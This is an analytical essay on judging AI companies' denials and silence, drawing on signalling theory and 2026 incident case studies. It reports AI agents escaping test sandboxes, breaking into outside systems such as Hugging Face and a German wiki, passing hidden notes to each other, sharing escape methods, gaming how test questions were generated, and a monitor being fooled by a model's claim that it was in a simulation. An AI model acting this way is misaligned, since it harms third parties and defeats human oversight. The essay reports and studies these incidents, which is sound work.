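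Rep. Casar was right to ask whether Anthropic could affirm that there were only three incidents. Anthropic had replied to his first letter on 24 August, and his office complained on 2 September that the reply did not fully answer it. A week later, the public learned of a fourth incident. The missing transcripts also turned up in August, so the dates alone don't show whether Anthropic had found the fourth incident when it wrote its reply.

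Anthropic then searched a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts from its tests, training environments and other internal logs. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

This is a much stronger negative finding than the one in July, mostly because the search covered more. Its detection rate is harder to judge. The search found all four known incidents again, but that is a small test. By the exact version of the rule of three, four successes out of four are compatible with a search that misses up to 53% of such incidents, and the people who designed the search already knew what these four looked like. Each stage of the search can also miss incidents. If the records covered 95% of what mattered and each of the two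 stages caught 90%, the search would still miss 23% of incidents.

The second stage may have missed some incidents. Anthropic tested whether one of its existing monitors, also built on a Claude model, would have caught the worst of the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written claim to be in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only what the model had done, the figure rose to about 50%. The wide search did find that incident, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it shows that a reviewer can read the right transcript and still accept the model's explanation.

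The severity limit also mattered. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases significantly less severe than the four break-ins and said their real-world impact was minimal. They do not contradict the September finding, but anyone who had shortened it to "no other incidents" would have been wrong.

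### The retracted claim about what Claude believed

The count of incidents went from three to four. Anthropic's explanation of them changed more.

In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment ...". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test, so Anthropic was mostly blaming the open internet connection. It based this judgement on the reasoning Claude wrote during the runs, in which Claude kept describing the real internet as part of a simulation. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped when it realised its target was real.

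Six weeks later Anthropic conceded that it had been too confident in July, because it had inferred the models' beliefs from their own statements alone. In the meantime its researchers had restarted the runs from chosen points and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been misaligned in two ways: they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could lead to harm. The newest model's decision to stop had seemed reassuring, but when researchers replayed its run, it continued the attack most of the time, so the decision may have been luck.

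The July explanation was probably sincere, and Anthropic corrected it without waiting for anyone to disprove it. That is evidence that the chance of a false denial is low, but not that the chance of knowing is high, at least for this kind of claim. A company can establish from its logs within days that a model entered somebody's system, but a week spent reading the model's own account could not establish why it did so. Early statements about causes therefore deserve less weight than early statements about events. September's explanation could also change, since METR had yet to investigate.

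### The classifiers that were off

The July incidents went unnoticed because nobody was looking where they could have been detected. In the other failure Anthropic disclosed that summer, the same fault created the risk and disabled the means of detecting it.

Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that read conversations and block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A software setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so none of this traffic reached review.

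In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic published its first risk report and rated the risk "very low". It later acknowledged that this report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it now rates the February risk as low. The company had almost no chance of knowing about misuse on those platforms in February, and its rating was an honest summary of evidence that didn't cover them.

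Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it used a Claude model to review everything the contractors had typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers, and 62 came from neither. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

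Coverage here was about as good as it could be, and the 62 transcripts got a full reading, but the red-teaming ones did not. If the 30 came from the 378 that the model had flagged, then by the rule of three up to about 10% of those, or some 35 transcripts, could still have involved misuse. A malicious contractor would also be hardest to spot in the red-teaming transcripts, because asking for dangerous information was the job. Anthropic conceded that before April a would-be attacker could probably have got hired at one of its vendors. So the review makes large-scale misuse unlikely, but a small number of bad actors remains possible.

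Anthropic concluded that the discovery implied a higher likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us". This is sound reasoning about *k*, because a gap that lasts eleven months is evidence about the company's ability to notice gaps in general. Such a gap should also weaken other reassurances that depended on the same monitoring.

Mowshowitz quotes a second example from the same risk report. Developers try to keep a model's written reasoning out of the scoring process used in training, because a model whose reasoning affects its score may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic found that the reasoning had leaked into the scoring in 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It wrote that it had previously believed it had removed almost all such leaks, "only to discover additional sources". After a few such corrections, outsiders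 should take a claim that the problem is fixed to cover only the leaks the developer knows about.

Outsiders know about these failures because Anthropic disclosed them. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Lowering *k* for Anthropic alone would be a mistake, because other developers run similar systems under similar pressure, and doing so would reward the companies that have looked least or disclosed least.

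### What OpenAI knew and when

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face shows a different obstacle. Some people at OpenAI had seen warning signs, but the information did not reach anyone who understood it. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk that OpenAI staff gave at a security conference.

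| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees AI agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders discover that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
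| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents; OpenAI asks whether it is affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learns that Hugging Face has already done so, because the attackers used them |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

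After Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack, OpenAI regarded itself as a possible victim for four more days. It realised that its own agents were responsible only when Hugging Face told it about the credentials. News coverage left out this delay. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

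If a reporter had asked on 17 July whether OpenAI was behind the attack, a denial would have been sincere but false. OpenAI would have had some apparent grounds for it, since its engineers had found and closed a serious compromise less than two weeks earlier. OpenAI says its incident response leaders had not understood what the agents' messages to each other meant, and that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It later brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to assess the models' behaviour.

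The search formula needs one more term to cover this. Let *e* be the chance that a finding reaches the people who write the statement, in a form they understand. Then:

chance of knowing = *c* × *d* × *e*

With coverage of 70% and detection of 80%, the chance of knowing is 56%. It falls to 28% if there is only an even chance (*e* = 50%) that the news reaches whoever makes the statement. In a large company *e* may well be the smallest of the three, and an outsider can't infer it from a press officer's confidence. So a statement from the security team that ran the investigation is stronger evidence than the same statement from a spokesperson who was briefed on it.

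Some organisations state the limits of their knowledge. METR faced the same question about its own tests that summer. In August it wrote that it had done "an initial scan" and currently had no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and it promised a fuller update (METR, 2026). An outsider can give that statement modest weight, in line with the limited check METR described.

### Claims that a model lacks an ability

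Developers also make negative disclosures about what their models can do, for instance that a model cannot replace their researchers or give much help with a new biological weapon. These claims depend on tests, and a weak test understates ability. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may mean either that it can't or that the tester gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too few attempts.

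A model that succeeds at a dangerous task one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row 35% of the time, and the tester may then report that it lacks the ability. A user who makes a hundred attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. Testers are less likely to miss an ability if they give the model more time, more attempts and better tools, and turn off its safeguards. To measure what their models could really do, Anthropic and OpenAI both ran their cybersecurity tests without the usual safeguards, which is part of the reason the accidents were so serious.

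None of this helps if the model conceals what it can do. Anthropic's argument that misalignment risk is low starts with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but the company concedes in its risk report that they might be stronger than it believes.

A test can also be too easy. If a model gets nearly full marks, the test cannot distinguish a model just below a danger threshold from one well above it, so the score is not evidence either way. The concrete tests of research ability that had stopped registering gains had this problem. Anthropic's CoBench is more useful. It asks models to diagnose real problems from the company's past work, excluding those that an earlier model solved reliably. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and a stronger internal model 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The models could have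 scored much higher, which would have been bad for the company, so their actual scores provide some evidence.

The evidence on whether AI is speeding up research was weaker. Anthropic's threshold for extra safeguards in this area is a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automation. Its February report relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which gave "little evidence about the level of overall risk", as METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR objected to the sample size and to the framing and coarseness of the questions, and its earlier research had shown that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. In August Anthropic again said that its models were below the threshold. METR then examined the claim with extensive access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's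 Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The two could disagree without Anthropic having hidden anything. The effect of automation on the pace of progress is hard to measure, and a company that measures it badly can sincerely report that it is below the threshold.

Tests of how a model tends to behave have the same limits as tests of ability. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the four incidents. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the rules. When it built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates probably overstate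 misbehaviour in ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke it and the model was correct when it decided that the scene was fake. Even so, in most runs of the new exercise, Mythos 5 showed behaviour that the earlier checks had missed.

A clean test result is better evidence of safety if the same test has detected a dangerous model before. In one of Anthropic's new tests, which recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, none of the company's current models carried out the attack. That result alone might mean only that the test was bad at provoking an attack. But Anthropic also tested a model that it had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating, and that model attacked in 38% of runs, so the test can detect at least one kind of dangerous model.

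Weak capability tests also weaken other reassurances that depend on them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August rating on METR's behalf, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

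## What an organisation gains or loses by denying

An organisation that knows about a problem can admit it, deny it or avoid the question. How often it falsely denies it, the *f* in the formula, depends on what it expects to gain and lose. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s with models in which one party knows something and another has to decide what to believe.

### Costly signals

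In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers can tell able workers from less able ones before hiring them. Every applicant wants to look able, so employers learn nothing from an applicant's own word. A degree can help, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to get. Suppose employers pay graduates an extra $50,000, and a degree costs an able person $30,000 in fees and effort but costs a less able person $70,000. Only able people will get one. If it cost everyone $30,000, everyone would get one, and employers could no longer use it to tell them apart.

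A signal works when the gain from sending it is more than an honest sender loses by sending it and less than a dishonest sender would lose. Opening internal records to outside reviewers has roughly this property. A company with nothing to hide loses some staff time and secrecy, while a company with a hidden incident also risks its discovery. An advertising campaign about safety costs both companies the same.

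The sacrifice also has to be relevant to the concern. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and forfeited the contract. Its stated objections were to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money over those issues. It is much weaker evidence that the company's risk reports leave nothing out.

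### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that carries no extra penalty for the speaker if it is false. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain when it can still be informative, using a worker, Sally, who applies to a company, Rayco. In the first example, Sally would enjoy a demanding job if she is able and hate it if she isn't, so she has no reason to lie about her ability and Rayco can believe her. In the second, the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor her work, so she wants it either way. She will claim to be able whatever the truth, and Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

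A company accused of hiding an incident is usually in Sally's second position, since it wants outsiders to think it innocent either way. If it loses no more by a false denial than by a true one, companies that know of a problem will issue denials as often as innocent ones do. Then *f* equals *s*, and the likelihood ratio is (1 − *k*) + *k* × 1 = 1, however likely the company was to know of the problem.

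*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies the intermediate case, where the speaker wants to exaggerate but only by a limited amount. Suppose a model's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The company knows the number and wants outsiders to believe it is higher by an amount *b*. Outsiders can't rely on an exact figure, because the company would add *b* to it, and if they subtracted *b* the company would add more. But they may be able to rely on a rough category.

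Suppose *b* = 0.1 and the company can say only whether its number is above or below 0.3. Outsiders who hear "below" will guess 0.15, the middle of that range, and those who hear "above" will guess 0.65. A company whose true number is 0.2 would like outsiders to believe 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, the company does best by truthfully saying "below".

The cut-off, *x*, has to leave a company exactly on it indifferent between the two answers. Its preferred belief, *x* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between *x*/2 and (1 + *x*)/2, which gives:

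*x* = 1/2 − 2*b*

As the company's wish to exaggerate, *b*, grows, the cut-off falls. When *b* reaches 1/4, the cut-off is zero, so the "below" category disappears and the company's statements carry no information. When *b* is smaller, a rough rating such as "low" or "moderate" can be believable where a precise percentage would not be.

### Lying costs and reputation

A false denial usually has some downside for the organisation. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models this as a cost that rises with the size of the lie. The cost may come from penalties if somebody later checks, the work of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying. Laws against misleading investors add to the penalties for some statements. If the cost is zero, the result is cheap talk, and if it is very large, speakers tell something close to the truth.

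In between, almost everyone exaggerates somewhat, and listeners expect this. Because listeners discount what they hear, a speaker who gave an accurate account would seem worse than they are, so even fairly honest speakers exaggerate. Kartik's example is stock analysts, who tend to recommend a company's shares too warmly when their firms also do business with it.

Speakers with the best news all give the most favourable rating, because no better one is available. If AI companies behave this way, "very low" is the least precise risk rating they can give, because it covers both excellent and fairly good situations. In that case, Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" for misalignment risk was more informative than another "very low" would have been.

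A speaker may also want to be believed next time. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models listeners who are unsure of a speaker's motives and can judge them only by past conduct. The speaker builds credibility by being accurate, and may at some point gain more by using that credibility to mislead them. Even a speaker whose interests are opposed to the listener's therefore has a reason to tell the truth for a while.

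Anthropic's record of disclosing its own break-ins and disabled filters is good evidence that it admits embarrassing faults. It is weaker evidence about what the company would do if one admission threatened its survival, because a lie might then be worth more than the reputation it put at risk.

Reputation also restrains a company only when critics know what it is doing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that in June 2026 Anthropic was quietly downgrading certain requests to Fable 5, and that it changed course within days once critics objected.

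### When a false denial pays

The forces above fit into a simple decision model. Let *G* be what an organisation gains if people believe its denial, compared with not denying. Let *p* be the chance that someone exposes the denial as false, and *L* the extra loss the organisation then suffers for having denied. The damage from the problem itself doesn't belong in *L*, because exposure would bring that anyway. An organisation that knows of the problem and cares only about these amounts will deny it when:

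*G* > *p* × *L*

Suppose a false denial would bring in $50 million and exposure would cost an extra $400 million. The lie pays on average if the chance of exposure is below 50/400, or 12.5%.

Lies take time to be exposed, so a decision-maker who looks only a short way ahead will disregard much of the risk. If the chance of exposure is 2% a month, a lie has about a 6% chance of being exposed within three months and about a 38% chance within two years.

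| How far ahead the decision-maker looks | Chance of exposure | Expected loss | Lie for $50 million? | Lie for $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6% | $24 million | Yes | Yes |
| 12 months | 22% | $86 million | No | Yes |
| 24 months | 38% | $154 million | No | No |

A product launch, funding round or share sale raises the gain from a denial and can also shorten the horizon, especially for executives who expect to sell their shares and leave. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*. A reassurance that raised the share price by 1% would have been worth about $800 million. This illustrates the incentive and is not evidence that Anthropic acted on it. A share sale also exposes a company to heavier penalties for false statements, so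 *L* rises along with *G*.

The timing of a denial can greatly affect how much it should reassure an outsider. Suppose that an organisation with a problem has a 90% chance of knowing about it, and that those that know would deny it 10% of the time in ordinary times but 50% of the time just before a share sale. If organisations that have no problem, or don't know of one, issue denials 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio for a denial is 0.21 in ordinary times and 0.66 before the sale. A denial would then lower an outsider's estimated probability of a problem from 20% to 5% in ordinary times, but only to 14% before the sale.

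The chance of exposure depends heavily on how many people know. If each insider has an independent 2% chance of leaking within a year, a secret shared by five people has about a 10% chance of getting out, and one shared by a hundred has an 87% chance. Outsiders can therefore put more trust in a denial of something that whole teams would have seen. Exit agreements like OpenAI's lower the chance of exposure.

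The model also explains why misleading true statements are so common. Suppose a misleading statement brings in $35 million instead of the $50 million from an outright lie, but costs only $150 million if exposed, because the company can point out that every word was accurate. At a 20% chance of exposure, the lie loses $30 million on average and the misleading statement gains $5 million, so a company with these incentives would mislead people but never tell the lie.

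### People who won't lie

Some people won't lie even when it pays. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 studies with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. In a typical study, each participant rolls a die in private, reports the result and receives more money for reporting a higher number. Nobody can catch an individual liar, but researchers can compare the group's reports with the results expected if everyone were honest.

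If the top payment is $1, people who report honestly take home about 50 cents on average, and people who always lie to get the most take home $1. Participants took home 62 cents on average, so they gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the payments 500-fold made little difference to this.

The same researchers ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why. Participants exaggerated less when a computer made the draw and the researchers could see the true result, even though there was no penalty for lying. When the share of winning draws rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points. The best-fitting explanation is that people want both to be honest and to look honest, and a false claim to have won is more believable when many people really have won. López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2012), in *Why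 do people tell the truth?*, tested the dislike of lying on its own. If only the other known motives mattered, nobody in their experiment would have told the truth, but more than a third of participants did.

These results are a reason to doubt that every company lies whenever it would gain by lying, but they can't give us a value for *f*. The participants were individuals who answered for themselves, with no accuser and fairly small amounts of money at stake. In a company, one person may know the facts, another may write the statement and a third may read it out, so that nobody feels like the liar. Employees may also feel that they are protecting their colleagues. On the other hand, a corporate lie often needs several people to go along with it, and any of them may refuse or leak. The die-rolling studies can't show which of these effects is stronger.

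The finding about common good results may, worryingly, also apply to denials. If most companies that face a certain accusation are innocent, a guilty company's denial will look ordinary. Companies may therefore be most tempted to make false denials where outsiders were least suspicious to begin with.

### Denials that raise suspicion

An unprompted denial can have a likelihood ratio above 1. Farrell and Rabin describe listeners as starting from the usual meaning of the words and then wondering, "Why would she want me to think that?" Suppose 1% of companies without a data leak announce, unprompted, that they have had no leak, and 5% of companies with one do so because they expect a news story. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises a 2% probability of a leak to about 9%.

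This reasoning doesn't apply to negative disclosures made on a schedule or in answer to standard questions. Anthropic rates the same kinds of risk in each of its risk reports, so the presence of a rating isn't suspicious. Altman also had an obvious occasion to say that OpenAI's undisclosed incidents were no worse than the public ones, because he was promising to disclose more of them.

A second case is an organisation that answers only the allegations that look credible. Imagine 1,000 rumours about a company, 50 of them true. Details or a named source make 125 of the rumours look credible, 30 of them true and 95 false. The company denies those 125 and ignores the rest. Someone who knows only that the company denied a rumour should raise their probability that it is true from 5% to 24% (30/125).

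But someone who had read the rumour and seen that it looked credible would already have been at 24%, and the denial wouldn't move them. The first person learned from the denial only that the rumour was one of the credible ones. If the company admitted ten of the 30 true rumours and denied the other 20, a denial would lower the careful reader's estimate from 24% to 20/115, or 17%. So an outsider should read the allegation before treating a reply to it as a bad sign.

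An organisation's decision to answer a rumour can reveal which rumours it takes seriously, but a denial isn't confirmation, despite the saying that nothing is true until it has been officially denied. For a denial to make a rumour with a 5% chance of being true more likely true than false, the organisation would have to deny true rumours more than 19 times as often as false ones. Even if it denied every true rumour, it would have to deny fewer than one in 19 false ones. A government or company that ignores nearly all gossip might come close to that ratio, but one that routinely rejects false stories can't. Researchers can measure reply rates where allegations are public and dated, as with those published by short sellers, who profit when a company's share price falls.

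### Warnings as marketing

People often trust an admission because the speaker seems to lose by making it, but an AI company that warns that its model is dangerous also tells customers that the model is powerful. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations, citing its hacking abilities. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Altman compared this to telling people you had nearly bombed them and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, so he had his own reasons to make the accusation.

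Others without a competing product agree with him at least partly. The AI critic Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, calls the pattern "scare, hype, release" and traces it to 2019, when OpenAI said its GPT-2 model was too dangerous to release in full. Some of the people behind that announcement, including Dario Amodei, later founded Anthropic. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathises with the cynics, noting that Anthropic called Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public and released Fable, a version with safeguards, two months later. An honest company that needed two months to build the safeguards would have done the same.

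Jacob Coxon, who resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" this and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that AI researchers backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, answered that the belief can be sincere and still help to sell the technology, whether or not anyone intends it to. Sincerity still matters to outsiders, because a company that believes its warning is less likely to have invented the evidence.

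There is some evidence that danger is not a reliable sales pitch. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. However, Anthropic ran a commercial in July 2026 about asking "hard questions" of AI, and Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, read it as hinting at catastrophe. But Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues airlines learned that voicing a fear about yourself is worse than silence, because people come to associate you with that fear.

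Looking dangerous has also hurt Anthropic. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes how the US government put Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls in June. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had to suspend access worldwide, days after filing plans to sell shares. The government cited jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, so the company's own warnings may not have caused the order. Anthropic called the jailbreaks minor and overblown. Its incentive to stress danger reversed once its audience was a regulator that could shut off its products.

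An outsider can account for these incentives with the same ratio as before. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has a dangerously capable model, and that 60% of companies with such a model would warn about it. If only 5% of companies with an ordinary model would give the same warning, a warning raises the probability to 75%. If 30% would, because warnings help sell the product, a warning is weaker evidence but still raises the probability to 33%.

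What the company admits also matters. A company that says its model is too good at hacking to release is also advertising the model. If it says its biological-weapons filters were off for eleven months, the most it can hope to gain is a reputation for candour. When a company says its model is extraordinarily powerful but poses little risk, both claims serve its interests, so neither counts as an admission against interest.

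### What reputation restrains

AI companies have made promises about safety as well as statements of fact, and the promises have not lasted well. The *AI Safety Index* of July 2026 found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute behind the index has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that its reviewers largely share its concerns. That is a reason to be careful with the index's grades, but the changes to the pledges are in the companies' own published policies.

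Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they would support a slowdown or pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, every such call applies only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on verifiable terms, and no company has promised to go first. A company that never expects to stop could make the same offer without giving anything up, so the offer is almost no evidence of its intentions.

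The risk to their reputation seems to deter companies from making false statements of fact more than from breaking promises. A company that rewrites a policy in public hasn't lied, and when its main rivals do the same, customers who dislike the change have few alternatives. Outsiders should therefore give less weight to "we will not release a model above this threshold" than to "this model is below the threshold", even when the same company makes both statements at the same time.

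The weaker pledges may even have made companies more honest when they say a model is below a threshold. If crossing a threshold forced a company to halt development, a false claim to be below it could be worth billions, and the people measuring the model would be under pressure to find that it fell short. Without the forced halt, the company gains less by skewing the result, but the result also matters much less.

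## Silence, refusals to comment and unreported incidents

A company that knows about a problem can also say nothing. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that under some conditions outsiders should treat silence as a sign of the worst news, because every company with better news discloses it. Economists call this unravelling.

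### How unravelling works

Suppose AI companies have five levels of safety, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and each level is equally common. Every company knows its own level and can either prove it with no effort or expense or stay silent, but it can't fake the proof. Outsiders assume that a silent company is at the average level of all silent companies. Each company wants the highest rating it can get.

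| Levels still silent | Rating outsiders give to silence | Levels that gain by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

Suppose companies are spread evenly across levels 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and each can prove its level. If every company kept quiet, outsiders would rate them all at the average, 3, so those at levels 4 and 5 would come forward. The average of the rest would then fall to 2, so companies at level 3 would do better by proving their level too. This continues until only the worst companies are silent.

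A company can prove a test score by letting other people rerun the test, but it has no easy way to prove that its models have never caused an incident. Even a safe company may have only its word to offer on incidents, so silence about them is less suspicious than silence about test scores.

### What stops it

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) considers outsiders who don't know whether a company has any news. Suppose that half of 100 companies have measured their safety. The 50 that haven't can't prove anything, and their average level is 3. If the 10 measured companies at level 1 and the 10 at level 2 also stay silent, outsiders will rate silent companies at (50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2)/70, or about 2.6. That is above the true level of those 20 companies, so they stay silent, while measured companies at level 3 and above disclose. Of the 70 silent companies, 20 are hiding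 a poor result and 50 have no result to report.

If 90 of the 100 companies have measured their safety, outsiders rate a silent company at about 1.7, and only companies that measured level 1 hide their results. So silence is a worse sign from a company that probably knows how safe it is. Companies therefore have a reason to be vague about how closely they monitor their models, since outsiders who think a company may have missed a problem will read less into its silence.

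Disclosure can also be expensive, as Verrecchia (1983) showed in *Discretionary Disclosure*. If proof costs a company the equivalent of 0.75 of a level, unravelling stops with levels 1 and 2 still silent. A company at level 2 would have 1.25 left after paying for proof, but gets 1.5 by staying silent. If proof costs 1.2 levels, level 3 stays silent too.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that details of how a company uses its own models could reveal its research strategy to competitors, help people get around its safeguards, or attract regulators' attention. They think developers could reduce most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to trusted third parties. A company that cites trade secrets may therefore be honest, but this is a weaker reason for silence if a summary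 would have been enough.

Finally, listeners may be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, a laboratory experiment with the same five levels as the example above. A sender received a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could show it to a receiver or withhold it, but could not misreport it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high guesses, so in theory every sender with a number above 1 should have shown it.

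Senders showed high numbers but often withheld low ones, and receivers who saw no number guessed too high. Senders predicted these guesses accurately on average, and those who expected higher guesses withheld more. Withholding a low number benefits the sender when receivers guess too high. For example, if every sender with a 1 and half of those with a 2 stay silent, the average hidden number is 1.33. If receivers guess 2 anyway, a sender with a 1 gains a point by hiding it, and a sender with a 2 loses nothing.

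Receivers became more sceptical when the researchers told them the true number after every round. People who follow AI companies rarely get such feedback, because they don't learn about the incidents that companies successfully hide. They probably resemble the receivers who got no feedback, although regulators and professional forecasters should do better than laboratory volunteers.

### No comment

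Outsiders can use a likelihood ratio to weigh a refusal to comment, as they can with a denial. If a company refuses to comment on every allegation, the ratio is 1, and outsiders learn nothing from a single refusal.

A company that usually answers allegations might refuse to comment on 10% of false ones, because it is busy or cautious, and on 70% of true ones. A refusal would then be seven times as likely if the allegation were true, and would raise an outsider's estimate that it is true from 20% to 64%. To interpret a refusal, outsiders therefore need to know how the company handled earlier allegations, including those that turned out to be false.

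A policy of never commenting works only if the organisation keeps to it even when the truth would help its case. The US Navy's policy was to neither confirm nor deny that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons. In 1985 New Zealand, which had decided to keep out nuclear-armed ships, turned away the destroyer USS Buchanan because the United States would not say whether it carried nuclear weapons. A denial might have got the ship into port, but people would then have taken the Navy's next refusal to comment as a yes.

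In 1975 the journalist Harriet Ann Phillippi asked the CIA for records about the Glomar Explorer, a ship the agency had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed, and lawyers still call this kind of answer a Glomar response. It is useful when refusing to release records would reveal that they exist.

The US government can order a company to hand over user data and forbid it to tell anyone. Some companies therefore regularly publish a statement, called a warrant canary, that they have never received such an order, and remove it if they do. Reddit included one in the report it published in early 2015 and left it out a year later. Its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment either way. A reader could reasonably infer that an order had arrived, because Reddit had little other reason to drop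 the statement and gave no innocent explanation. The removal of a canary is weaker evidence if the company updates it carelessly or has changed lawyers.

The same test applies to a single reply that addresses only some points. If a company flatly denies one allegation and says nothing about another, it has shown that it is willing to deny things it considers false.

### OpenAI's German wiki incident

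*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters, 4 September 2026) described a case that OpenAI had not made public. The journalists had early access to a report by Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd and two colleagues, who had found the activity in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised behaviour by AI agents.

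The site was DSEwiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers counted roughly 17,000 posts by agents there and about 1,000 on other sites. The agents were working on timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web. OpenAI had apparently meant them only to read the internet, but they found a way to write to it, passed each other answers, and shared methods of escaping their restrictions. Some tried to predict future questions by working out how the test generated them. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents set up backups.

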